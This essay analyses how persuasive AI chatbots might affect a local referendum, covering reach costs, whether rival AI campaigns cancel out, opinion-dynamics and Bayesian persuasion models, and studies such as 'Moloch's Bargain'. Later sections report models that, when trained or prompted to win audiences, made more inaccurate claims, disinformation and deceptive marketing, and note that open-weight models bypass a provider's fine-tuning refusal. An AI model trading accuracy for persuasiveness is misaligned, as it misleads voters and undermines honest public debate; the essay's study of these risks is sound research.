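If the water company showed the same ad to all 50,000 residents and got the same response rate, it would have about 440 conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of a yes vote by five percentage points, the lasting effect the researchers assume, the company would gain about 22 votes. It would gain 2,500 if every resident had the conversation.

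Field effects may also be smaller than survey effects among people who receive the message. The team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video ad's survey effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots.

This affects the study's best-known result, that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and ads cost $100. The calculation assumes that the ad keeps only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest answer any expert gave, while the chatbot keeps all of it. At the experts' median answer of 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. A campaign would then do better to buy ads, at least with the chatbots of early 2025.

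### Will these limits last?

Better AI does little to remove the limits on how many people a campaign can reach. A more persuasive model doesn't make anyone open a message from a stranger or give voters more time to read. Platforms can also make it harder for automated accounts to reach people by checking who runs them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the amount of content people see varies far more than the persuasiveness of messages, so reach may matter more than skill.

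Knowledge of AI might help too. The researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News that people who know more about how AI models work are less susceptible to them. But it would be unwise to count on people discounting what an AI tells them, because in the 2025 experiments a chatbot that said it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

The argument on the other side is that an assistant people already use doesn't need an ad to reach them. Almost all of the expense in the Meta test was in getting attention, since finding each person through the unpaid ad cost about $3.63 and running the chatbot cost about five cents per conversation. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. This argument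 is strong for the companies that run the assistants but much weaker for the water company, which would still have to approach strangers unless it could buy or hack its way into an assistant they already use.

Because chatbot conversations are cheap, a campaign could also repeat them before the effect fades. Suppose that a chatbot talks to the same resident every month, that each conversation adds 13 points to her agreement, and that a third of the total effect remains by the next one. Her agreement, measured just after each conversation, would level off at about 19.5 points above where it started. If later conversations only restored what she had lost, the gain would never exceed 13 points, and if she stopped replying, it would shrink towards zero. Hackenburg and colleagues say that repeated conversations still need testing.

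## Do opposing campaigns cancel each other out?

Opposing AI campaigns can leave a town's average opinion unchanged while changing the opinions of nearly half its residents. The average is also a poor guide to who wins a vote, because a vote counts only which side each person chooses.

David Broockman, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, guessed in a December 2025 NBC News report that the effects of AI would cancel out if both sides used it. In the 1990s, John Zaller had already argued that political messages move people a great deal, and that researchers find small effects mostly because opposing messages offset each other. If Zaller was right, two very persuasive AI systems could work against each other for months and barely change the polls.

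The guess that opposing campaigns cancel out depends on several assumptions. For average opinion to stay the same, the two campaigns must reach equally many people and be equally persuasive. For each person's opinion to stay the same as well, the campaigns must reach the same people. The effect of hearing both sides must also equal the sum of the effects of hearing each alone, regardless of which came first.

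### Averages, individuals and votes

Suppose, for illustration, that only the water company and the farmers' group are campaigning in the reservoir town. Each conversation moves a resident 13 points towards the side the system is arguing for, about the effect in the British experiments. The company reaches 40% of the 50,000 residents and the farmers reach 30%, independently of each other.

| Whom the resident hears | Share of the town | Residents | Change in agreement |
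|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company | 28% | 14,000 | +13 |
| Only the farmers | 18% | 9,000 | −13 |
| Both | 12% | 6,000 | 0 |
| Neither | 42% | 21,000 | 0 |

The town's average agreement with the reservoir rises by 1.3 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Yet 46% of residents have moved by 13 points, up or down. If the farmers had not campaigned, the average would have risen by 5.2 points and 40% of residents would have moved. The farmers' campaign therefore removes three quarters of the first campaign's effect on the average but increases the number of people whose opinions have changed.

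If the two campaigns have independent audiences and each reaches a share r of the town, the average opinion doesn't move, but a share 2r(1 − r) of residents still change their opinions. That is half the town when each campaign reaches 50% of it, and 18% when each reaches 90%. In this case, the effects cancel for every resident only if both campaigns reach everybody.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, only a third of the company's effect remains when the farmers have their conversations, as in the American candidate experiment after a month.

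| Change to the example | Change in the town's average | Share of residents who have moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.3 | 46% |
| Nobody hears both campaigns | +1.3 | 70% |
| Everyone who hears the farmers also hears the company | +1.3 | 10% |
| The company's conversations move people 20 points | +4.1 | 58% |
| The company's conversations come a month before the farmers' | −2.2 | 58% |

Overlap greatly affects how many people change their views, but it doesn't affect the average. Timing can let the side that reaches fewer people come out ahead, as the farmers do in the last row.

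It also matters whom each side targets. Suppose half the residents start at 70 and the other half at 30. If the company talks only to the first group and the farmers only to the second, the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to 66. If each side goes after the other's supporters instead, the gap shrinks to 14. The average is 50 in both cases. Real campaigns would do some of each, because they want their own supporters to turn out as well as wanting converts. (The constant 13 points is a simplification here, as people who already agree with a proposal have less room to move.)

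Even a perfectly balanced contest can change who wins. Suppose 30,000 residents are mildly against the reservoir, at 45, and 20,000 are firmly for it, at 80. Everyone votes, and anyone above 50 votes yes. Without campaigns, the reservoir loses by 60% to 40%. Now each campaign reaches a random half of the town:

- 7,500 of the mild opponents hear only the company, rise to 58 and switch to yes.
- Another 7,500 of them hear only the farmers and fall to 32, but they were going to vote no anyway.
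- 5,000 of the firm supporters hear only the farmers, fall to 67 and still vote yes.

The reservoir now wins with 55% of the vote, although the two campaigns had equal reach and skill and the town's average opinion hasn't changed. If the lukewarm majority had been in favour, the reservoir would have lost. A side with broad but weak support can therefore lose a lot of votes even when the campaigns are evenly matched.

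### Can both sides be equally persuasive?

Two campaigns that use the same AI may still persuade people by different amounts. In the experiment before the 2024 US election, the pro-Harris chatbot shifted people by almost four points, clearly more than the pro-Trump chatbot did. Earth.com's *Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots* (2025) reports a pro-Trump shift of only 1.51 points, while Smithsonian Magazine gives a higher figure. If the electorate had been evenly split and everybody had talked to the other side's chatbot, the average would have moved towards Harris by about 1.2 points using Earth.com's figure, or a bit less than one point using Smithsonian Magazine's. Even a shift that small would matter in a close election.

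The difference can be much larger when a model argues more readily for one side than the other. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked several models to argue for or against conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for them, so only a debunker could use it to run a campaign. GPT-4o complied, but when told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points arguing for a theory and lowered it by 11 points arguing against one.

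Hackenburg and colleagues conclude in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that when both sides have access to the best systems, the developers gain leverage because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Whether the two sides cancel each other out would then depend on developers not using that leverage to favor one of them.

Training is another source of inequality. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the report of the large British study, points out that powerful organisations with privileged access to the study's training methods could gain a substantial advantage. It also implies that organisations with limited computing resources could use the same methods, so the gap might close once the methods spread. Before that happened, a new technique could easily give one side an advantage for a whole election.

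### What happens to people who hear both sides?

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published the best-known experiments on this in 2007, before AI chatbots. Adults and students read competing frames, meaning arguments that emphasise different aspects of an issue, about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition changed the influence of framing without eliminating it. For the reservoir town, this would mean that the farmers can't necessarily offset one strong argument by sending more messages.

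Their 2010 experiments, on urban growth and the Patriot Act (an American security law), separated competing messages in time. People who received the messages at different times usually gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with the opinion they had formed. People who got the same two messages together typically ended up with different opinions from people who got them apart, which counts against the assumption that order doesn't matter.

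AI could increase or reduce the advantage of going last. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left participants less opportunity to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed with less thought usually fade faster, which would favour the last speaker. But the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders', so there is little evidence so far that AI increases the advantage in this way.

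Zaller's account of two-sided message flows helps explain who changes their mind. People who follow politics closely hear both sides but tend to reject arguments that clash with their existing loyalties, while people who pay no attention hear neither side. If one side is louder, many of those who change their minds will be people who pay just enough attention to hear only that side. These people correspond to the 14,000 residents in the first table who hear only the company.

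There seems to be no published experiment in which two rival AI campaigns tried to persuade the same people in separate conversations, though a few come close.

In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and some of them then talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued for it. Their belief rose by 13.6 points from about 55. The researchers then told them that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

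Among participants who only talked to an AI that argued against their theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. If the effects were additive, people who heard first one side and then the other should have ended up about 1.5 points above their starting point. They ended up lower, perhaps partly because someone at 69 has further to fall than someone at 55. The second AI could also target exactly the right claims, and the researchers had told participants that the first one had misled them. The farmers' system would probably accuse the company's system of lying too, but residents would have less reason to believe it. Nobody heard the two AIs in the opposite order, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from the second AI going last.

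In the same experiment, the AI that argued for the conspiracy theories and the AI that argued against them had average effects of about the same size. But the AI promoting the theories had small effects on many people, while the debunking AI had large effects on fewer people. Of those who talked to the debunking AI, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the other AI. If each had reached half of a population, the average belief would hardly have changed, but most of the large shifts would have been away from the theories.

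Opposing arguments from the same AI model didn't cancel out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life and 1970s policy on supersonic aircraft. Each debate had three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose an answer, read the debate and chose again. The share who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

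In a comparison condition, participants dealt with a single AI, which argued for the correct answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. The share who were right barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Many people may have switched from wrong to right while about as many switched from right to wrong, with the effects cancelling out across the population.

The two debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously because, as Carro and colleagues note, earlier work had found that letting one answer the other within a round can bias the judge towards whoever speaks second. This is sensible experimental design, but it removes one of the main things a real campaign would try to exploit. The participants also had no particular loyalty to either answer, whereas people in the reservoir town may have a farm or a water bill at stake.

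Some other experiments let people take part in the argument. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had two GPT-4o debaters argue over whether a claim was true, in front of a person who could question either of them after each round. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a study with 480 people recruited in Japan, an AI persuader encouraged participants to do something while a second AI agent in the same conversation argued back. As the title indicates, people tended to follow when the second agent was persuaded. A rival campaign would have no reason to let its system be persuaded, so the study is more like a staged argument with a planned ending than a contest.

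In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 83 participants one chatbot that opposed their views, reinforced them or presented both sides. Everyone then discussed the issue with another person. Participants who had talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the other groups did. Hearing both sides from one source may therefore move people less than hearing only the side they disagree with. This is only weak evidence that opposing campaigns cancel out, because each chatbot had fewer than 30 participants on average, and one chatbot that calmly presents both sides may have little in common with two that are each trying to win people over.

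### One resident between two sources that never yield

Experiments rarely follow people through a long contest, so ideas about what would happen over months come mainly from mathematical models. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models a population of regular agents, who partly adopt the opinions of those they meet, and stubborn agents, who influence others but never change their own opinions. The stubborn agents might be political parties or media sources, and a persuasion system with a fixed goal also fits the description well.

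The simplest case has one regular person and two stubborn sources. Suppose a resident keeps getting messages about the reservoir. Each one comes from either the company, which stands at 100, or the farmers, who stand at 0, and a fair coin decides which. After each message she moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its sender. The fraction, θ, represents how much she trusts the sources:

new opinion = (1 − θ) × old opinion + θ × sender's position

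If θ is one half and she starts at 50, a message from the company moves her to 75 and a second one moves her to 87.5. A message from the farmers then moves her down to 43.75. Her position never settles, because however long she has been listening, a run of ten messages from the same side will eventually come and move her almost all the way to that side.

Her long-run average, m, must be the same before and after the next message, which is at 50 on average, so m = (1 − θ)m + 50θ. This gives m = 50 for any level of trust above zero, so the cancellation claim is exactly true for averages in this model.

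Now take the variance, v, which is her average squared distance from 50. A coin toss between 0 and 100 has a variance of 2,500, and each message is independent of the ones before it, so v = (1 − θ)²v + 2,500θ². This gives:

v = 2,500θ / (2 − θ)

The typical distance from her average (the standard deviation) is the square root of v. It is about 29 points when θ is one half, and 50 points when θ is 1 and she simply adopts the view of whoever spoke last. (On the paper's scale of 0 to 1, this largest variance is 1/4 by the paper's own formula, though its text says 1/2.)

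When θ is one half, her opinion on some distant date is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The last message determines which half of the scale she is in, the one before it determines which quarter, and so on, like successive digits of a binary number. If every digit is a fair coin toss, every number is equally likely. Because the last message determines her half of the scale, she always votes with whichever side contacted her last, even though she has heard equally from both over the years.

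A trust level of one half is probably too high for a stranger's chatbot. The 13-point effect, which moves someone from 50 to 63, corresponds to a θ of 0.26. With that value, her typical distance from 50 is about 19 points. Order still matters even if nothing fades. She ends up at 46.6 if she hears the company first and the farmers second, and at 53.4 if she hears the farmers first.

In the model, if both sides escalate from weekly to daily messages, her average and her typical distance from it stay the same, but she swings back and forth seven times as fast. If only the company sends more, so that two in three messages come from it, her average rises to 67 and she still fluctuates around that new average.

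Suppose all 50,000 residents are in her position, and each gets a separate random sequence of messages. With a θ of 0.26, each resident typically sits about 19 points from 50, but the town's average typically stays within a tenth of a point of 50. A pollster who looked only at the average would think the residents' opinions were settled. If a news event or an ad campaign put the same message in front of everyone at once, the residents would move together and the average would swing too.

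Acemoglu and colleagues extend the analysis to networks in which residents also influence each other. If two neighbours listen to each other, and one also listens to the farmers and the other to the company, each neighbour's long-run average opinion is the midpoint between the averages of her two sources. That is 33 for the first neighbour and 67 for the second, and both keep fluctuating around those averages. In large networks where opinions spread among residents much faster than the stubborn sources reach them, most people end up with roughly the same average and the same variance. They may still disagree at any given moment, because their opinions may fluctuate almost independently.

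Stubborn agents have a similar effect when people can only be for or against something. In the voter model, people copy the view of whoever they meet. Without stubborn agents, a finite connected network eventually reaches consensus, but Yildiz and colleagues (2013) showed that stubborn agents on opposite sides prevent this. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) mentions that they also studied where to place such agents for the greatest effect. A campaign with fewer accounts could therefore have more influence than its rival if it chose better-connected people to talk to.

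These models almost certainly exaggerate how much people would swing. The resident has no values or interests of her own and finds the hundredth message as persuasive as the first. The experiments also suggest that people drift back towards their original opinion when nobody is talking to them. If we include this crudely by letting half of her updates pull her back to 50 instead of towards a campaign, her typical distance from 50 falls from 19 points to 14, with a θ of 0.26. She would fluctuate even less if she trusted the messages less over time, and not at all if she blocked both senders. But as long as both sources keep reaching her and she gives them some weight, there is no reason for her opinion to settle.

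### Confidence and trust

A resident who has heard from both sides and one who has heard from neither might both rate their support for the reservoir at 50. The resident who has heard both sides may be more confident that the issue is finely balanced, or she may feel less sure of anything and be easy to persuade in the last week. A poll that measures only agreement wouldn't show how the two residents differ.

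There is little evidence about which is more common. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident at the start gained more from reading a debate, and that people's judgements were more reliable when they were very confident afterwards. If low confidence also makes people easier to persuade in political campaigns, and if hearing both sides lowers their confidence, each exchange would make the next message more effective, but both assumptions are guesses. People might just as well get better at resisting the arguments after hearing the replies.

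Effects on trust are less likely to cancel out, because opposing campaigns can push trust in the same direction. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people whose AI argued for a conspiracy theory and people whose AI argued against it changed their beliefs in opposite directions, but both groups came to trust generative AI more. Trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.37 in the second. In the study by Song and colleagues, however, people tended to lose trust in chatbots that opposed their views.

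People may prefer a chatbot that takes their side, which could explain both results. Participants in the conspiracy experiment had picked theories they found partly credible, so the AI that argued for a theory was broadly agreeing with them, and it gained more trust. In a contest between campaigns, many residents would meet one chatbot that agreed with them and one that didn't.

Neither study measured how noticing two AI systems contradict each other affects trust. The conspiracy experiment came close, but participants rated their trust in AI before the second AI corrected the first. If contradictions do reduce trust, they would do so regardless of which side was right or spoke last. In the reservoir town, the company's and the farmers' systems would both contribute to a loss of trust that the foreign state would welcome.

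## Does competition leave people better informed?

Competition between persuaders leaves people better informed if the persuaders can't fake their evidence and the audience hears all of them. AI campaigns don't reliably meet either condition. When researchers have trained or told AI models to be more persuasive, the models have often become less accurate too.

The hope that rivalry brings out the truth is much older than AI, and adversarial courts depend on it. If rivalry worked this way in the reservoir town, the water company's system and the farmers' system would each expose what the other left out, and residents would learn more than either operator wanted them to know. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this should happen.

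### The prosecutor's test

The standard model is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their main example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can choose any test of guilt, but he has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the test works.

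Without a test, the judge acquits everybody, because 30% is below her threshold. With a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better than either with a test that makes mistakes in only one direction. Suppose it comes back positive for every guilty defendant and also for a share q of the innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should lead the judge to this belief:

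probability of guilt = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The prosecutor wants q to be as large as possible without the probability falling below 50%. That means 0.7q = 0.3, so q is 3/7, or about 43%. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people test positive, and the judge convicts all 60.

No other test would get the prosecutor more convictions. A rational judge can't expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction, so her belief in guilt, averaged across all possible results, must equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share p of defendants and is at least 50% sure of guilt each time, those cases contribute at least 0.5p to the average. So 0.5p can't exceed 0.3, and p can't exceed 60%.

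The judge is never fooled, and she knows that half the people she convicts are innocent. But she gains nothing from the test, because she decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

### Adding a defence lawyer

Suppose a defence lawyer who wants as many acquittals as possible can also run any test. She can undo the prosecutor's plan with very little evidence. For example, her test might conclusively identify one of the 30 guilty defendants and be inconclusive for everyone else. The judge convicts that one person. The other 59 people who tested positive on the prosecutor's test include 29 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each is therefore 49% likely to be guilty, so the judge acquits them all, and convictions fall from 60 to 1.

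The prosecutor can respond by making his test slightly more accurate, so that it flags 29 innocent people instead of 30. The judge then again sees a 50% chance of guilt for 58 people, and convictions rise to 59. The defence lawyer can undercut him again, and so on. As long as one side leaves some uncertainty, the other can exploit it. Either side can end the contest by running a perfect test, which guarantees the prosecutor at least 30 convictions and the defence lawyer at most 30. The only stable outcome is therefore 30 convictions, with the judge learning the truth about everyone.

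This holds well beyond the courtroom. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies contests in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. If each side can run any test, a single decision-maker with a limited number of options learns enough to make her best choice in every equilibrium, except in special cases that depend on exact payoff values. If the sides' interests are nearly but not exactly opposed, she typically learns nearly everything. The result can hold even if lobbyists control only how many people their scientists test, as long as they can make the sample as large as they like.

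Earlier work pointed in the same direction. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can promote disclosure. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in 2017 that adding persuaders can't reduce the information revealed in equilibrium if each persuader has a rich enough choice of tests, including tests that depend on the results of other persuaders' tests. Ravindran and Cui conclude from their version that someone who has a few advisers and can add one more should choose whoever disagrees with them most.

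Learning the truth doesn't always leave a group of voters better off, though. Ravindran and Cui give an example with three voters, and I have changed only its setting and figures here.

Suppose the town is divided equally between the north, the south and the centre, and the pipe from the reservoir is equally likely to run through the north or the south. Households on the side it misses gain £100 in lower bills, those on the side it crosses lose £300 from the disruption, and those in the centre always gain. If nobody knows the route, households in the north and south expect to lose £100 on average, so the reservoir is voted down by two to one. If competition reveals the route, the centre and the side the pipe misses vote yes, so the reservoir is always approved. Households in the north and south, who make up two thirds of the town, would have been better off on average if nobody had found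 out the route.

### When competition reveals less

Several models with slightly different assumptions give much less encouraging results. Competition adds little information when the persuaders want the same thing. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes two experts advising a policymaker about a policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each expert has a small chance of being unbiased, and otherwise wants the policy whatever its merits. If that chance is 10%, both experts are biased 81% of the time and recommend the policy regardless. Overall, the policymaker makes the right decision only about 60% of the time, compared with 55% with one expert. Residents who heard only from the farmers and the charity, which both want a no vote, might learn similarly little from the second campaign.

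The policymaker does better if she can listen to only one expert, provided that both must commit in advance to how they will report and she can compare these commitments before choosing. Each expert would rather advise her himself than leave it to a rival whose aims he isn't sure of, so he promises to be slightly more honest than the rival. In equilibrium, the expert she picks tells her everything she needs to know. This result would be encouraging for residents with time for only one chatbot if campaigns made binding promises about what their chatbots will tell them, but none has.

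Competition can also fail when each persuader knows only its own part of the truth. Suppose ten firms bid to build the reservoir, and each has a 10% chance of being good. If they all reveal their quality, each has a 10% chance of winning the contract. But if nine reveal their quality and the tenth stays silent, the tenth wins whenever the other nine are bad, because the buyer prefers a firm that might be good to one it knows is bad. The other nine are all bad 39% of the time, so the tenth firm does better by staying silent, and full honesty isn't an equilibrium.

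The example follows Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025), who also calculate how much the town loses from the concealment in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*. With many such bidders, full information would be about 1.26 times as good for the town as the equilibrium. This ratio is never more than about 22 in the cases they cover, but it has no limit if a bad choice can do active harm, as a badly built dam presumably could.

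Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study a similar contest between two sellers. If the buyer picks whatever looks best after hearing from both, honesty is an equilibrium only for some prior beliefs about the sellers' quality. The buyer can always make honesty an equilibrium by committing beforehand to a suitable rule for responding to the sellers' reports. A single buyer might manage this, but 50,000 voters can hardly agree on such a rule in advance.

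When persuaders have a limited choice of tests, competition can leave the audience less informed. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, either persuader alone would run a test that moves the audience's belief from 50% to about 25% or 75%. When they compete, both run a nearly uninformative test that moves it to about 49% or 51%, because even this small shift spoils the rival's plan. The example is contrived, since each persuader benefits only if the audience's belief lands on one of a few exact values.

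### Do AI campaigns meet the conditions?

The encouraging results need most of the following conditions, and AI campaigns meet few of them.

| What the models assume | How it compares with the reservoir town |
|---|---|
| Persuaders report their evidence truthfully | A system can invent a statistic, or get one wrong without its operator noticing |
| The audience knows what evidence each side looked for | A resident sees the studies that a chatbot mentions, but not the ones it leaves out |
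| The audience hears every side | Many residents may hear from only one campaign |
| The audience weighs evidence rationally | People are bad at spotting inaccurate claims, and a long list of claims seems to sway them |
| The persuaders want opposite things | This is roughly true of the company and the farmers, but the foreign state gains from confusion |
| Each side can find out the whole truth | The company may be the only one that knows what the reservoir will really cost |

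Truthful reporting probably matters most. In the courtroom, the prosecutor can choose a misleading test, but he can't claim that a negative result was positive. Economists call communication without this restriction cheap talk. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, a persuader can then simply report the highest possible quality. A fully rational judge would ignore claims she couldn't check, and might learn nothing. A judge who believed some of them anyway could end up worse informed than before the trial.

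Real campaigns fall somewhere between the two cases. The water company has reasons not to get caught lying, since it has a legal department and customers who will still be there after the vote, while the foreign state has almost none. Campaigns also make many claims that a resident could check, and AI makes checking easier. She could ask her own assistant whether a study exists, and the farmers' system could read every planning document overnight to look for mistakes. This is the best argument for expecting AI to make competition more informative, but it depends on somebody doing the checking and on the resident hearing the result.

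### Training models to win over an audience

The economic models take the persuaders' honesty as given. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how learning from an audience's choices affects AI models' honesty. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice things they value.

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or article. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people read both and picked one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated all of these people from short biographies, some of which described film characters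 such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The researchers trained the models on these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it, and the researchers discard the losing message. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

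The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Problem measured | Messages with the problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures missing from the source | 5.7% → 7.2% |
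| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures missing from the source | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures missing from the source | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures missing from the source | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly more common. Across both training methods, problems increased in nearly every comparison. The main exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

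The study's abstract makes the trade-off sound more dramatic:

- a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric
- a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

The gains are in percentage points above an even split, whereas the increases in bad behaviour are relative to starting rates, most of which were low. The first two pairings also combine results from different trained models. Llama gained 4.9 points in votes, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products 5.7% more often, and the 14% rise came from the version trained by the other method.

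That 14% is also very weak evidence, because it amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and in two of the three checks the trained model had the same number of misleading pitches as the untrained one. The evidence that disinformation rose in Qwen's social media posts is much stronger. The count went from about 17 posts to 49, and the three checks of the trained model agreed closely.

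Here, a post counted as disinformation if GPT-4o found a number or quantity in it that wasn't in the source text. This catches errors like one in a post about a bombing in Quetta, where the trained model wrote 80 deaths and the article reported at least 78. But the check would also flag a true figure that came from elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim that didn't include a number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as convincingly on average, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and on social media it fell in three of the four comparisons. Learning to please an audience can clearly make a model less truthful, but how much seems to depend a lot on the audience.

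### Does this carry over to real campaigns?

El and Zou's simulation leaves out the fact-checking and rebuttal that are supposed to make competition informative. The simulated audience saw the two messages but not the source, so it couldn't penalise an invented figure, and neither writer could point out the other's mistakes. This is a decent model of someone comparing two ads in a feed, but a poor one of the farmers' system telling a resident that the company's figure is wrong. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

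Another limitation is that the study compared the trained models with untrained ones, rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Some of the decline in accuracy could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences.

The researchers ran one test on people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to survey participants, of whom 38 passed the attention checks. These participants preferred the trained Llama model's description 56.2% of the time, close to the result with the simulated audience. The test doesn't show that deception caused this preference. The researchers ran no such test for elections or social media.

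The findings also may not apply to current models, which are far more capable than the two 8-billion-parameter models in the study. A larger model might keep to its source more reliably, or might be better at finding misleading claims that persuade. Developers can also refuse to allow this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, although it accepted the sales and social media versions. Such refusals wouldn't stop an operator with an open-weight model, as each of the study's training runs took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

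### The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides better evidence from real people, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

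The things that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, with Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Training on successful conversations, with Llama models | No detectable change | +4.9 percentage points |

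In the second row's method, one model writes at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and another picks the one predicted to shift the person's opinion most. This is fairly close to a campaign testing many versions of its messages and keeping the most persuasive ones.

Instructions had a similar effect to training. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive on average than just telling them to persuade. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive options would produce 15.9 points of persuasion and about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A resident who talked to the more persuasive system would therefore hear roughly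 seven false claims instead of one, but also about 16 true ones instead of five.

Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims wasn't associated with being more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Most likely, campaigns benefit from making many claims, and models that make many claims get more of them wrong.

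This is more hopeful than El and Zou's picture, because it suggests that an operator could remove the false claims without losing much persuasiveness. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is also avoidable. Among the models the researchers had trained in the same way for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But an operator has to care enough to check. If the company judges its system only by how many residents it wins over, it has no particular reason to notice that a third of the claims are wrong.

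### When would rivals correct each other?

Hearing an opposing AI helped people in both the Claude debates and the conspiracy experiment. But in these experiments, the correcting side had the same audience as its opponent and could respond to what the opponent had said. Campaigns often lack these advantages. The farmers' system can't see the company's private chats. It could ask a resident what the company told her, but she may not remember, and she may never have replied to the farmers.

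Even when a campaign knows about a rival's false claim, correcting it may not be worthwhile. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. As a very rough simplification, suppose every claim adds 0.3 points and the farmers' system has room for one more. A new argument would gain 0.3 points, while refuting one of the company's claims would win back at most the 0.3 points that claim had gained, and nothing if the resident had never heard it. Under these assumptions, correcting a rival would never gain more than adding another claim, whether or not the added claim was true.

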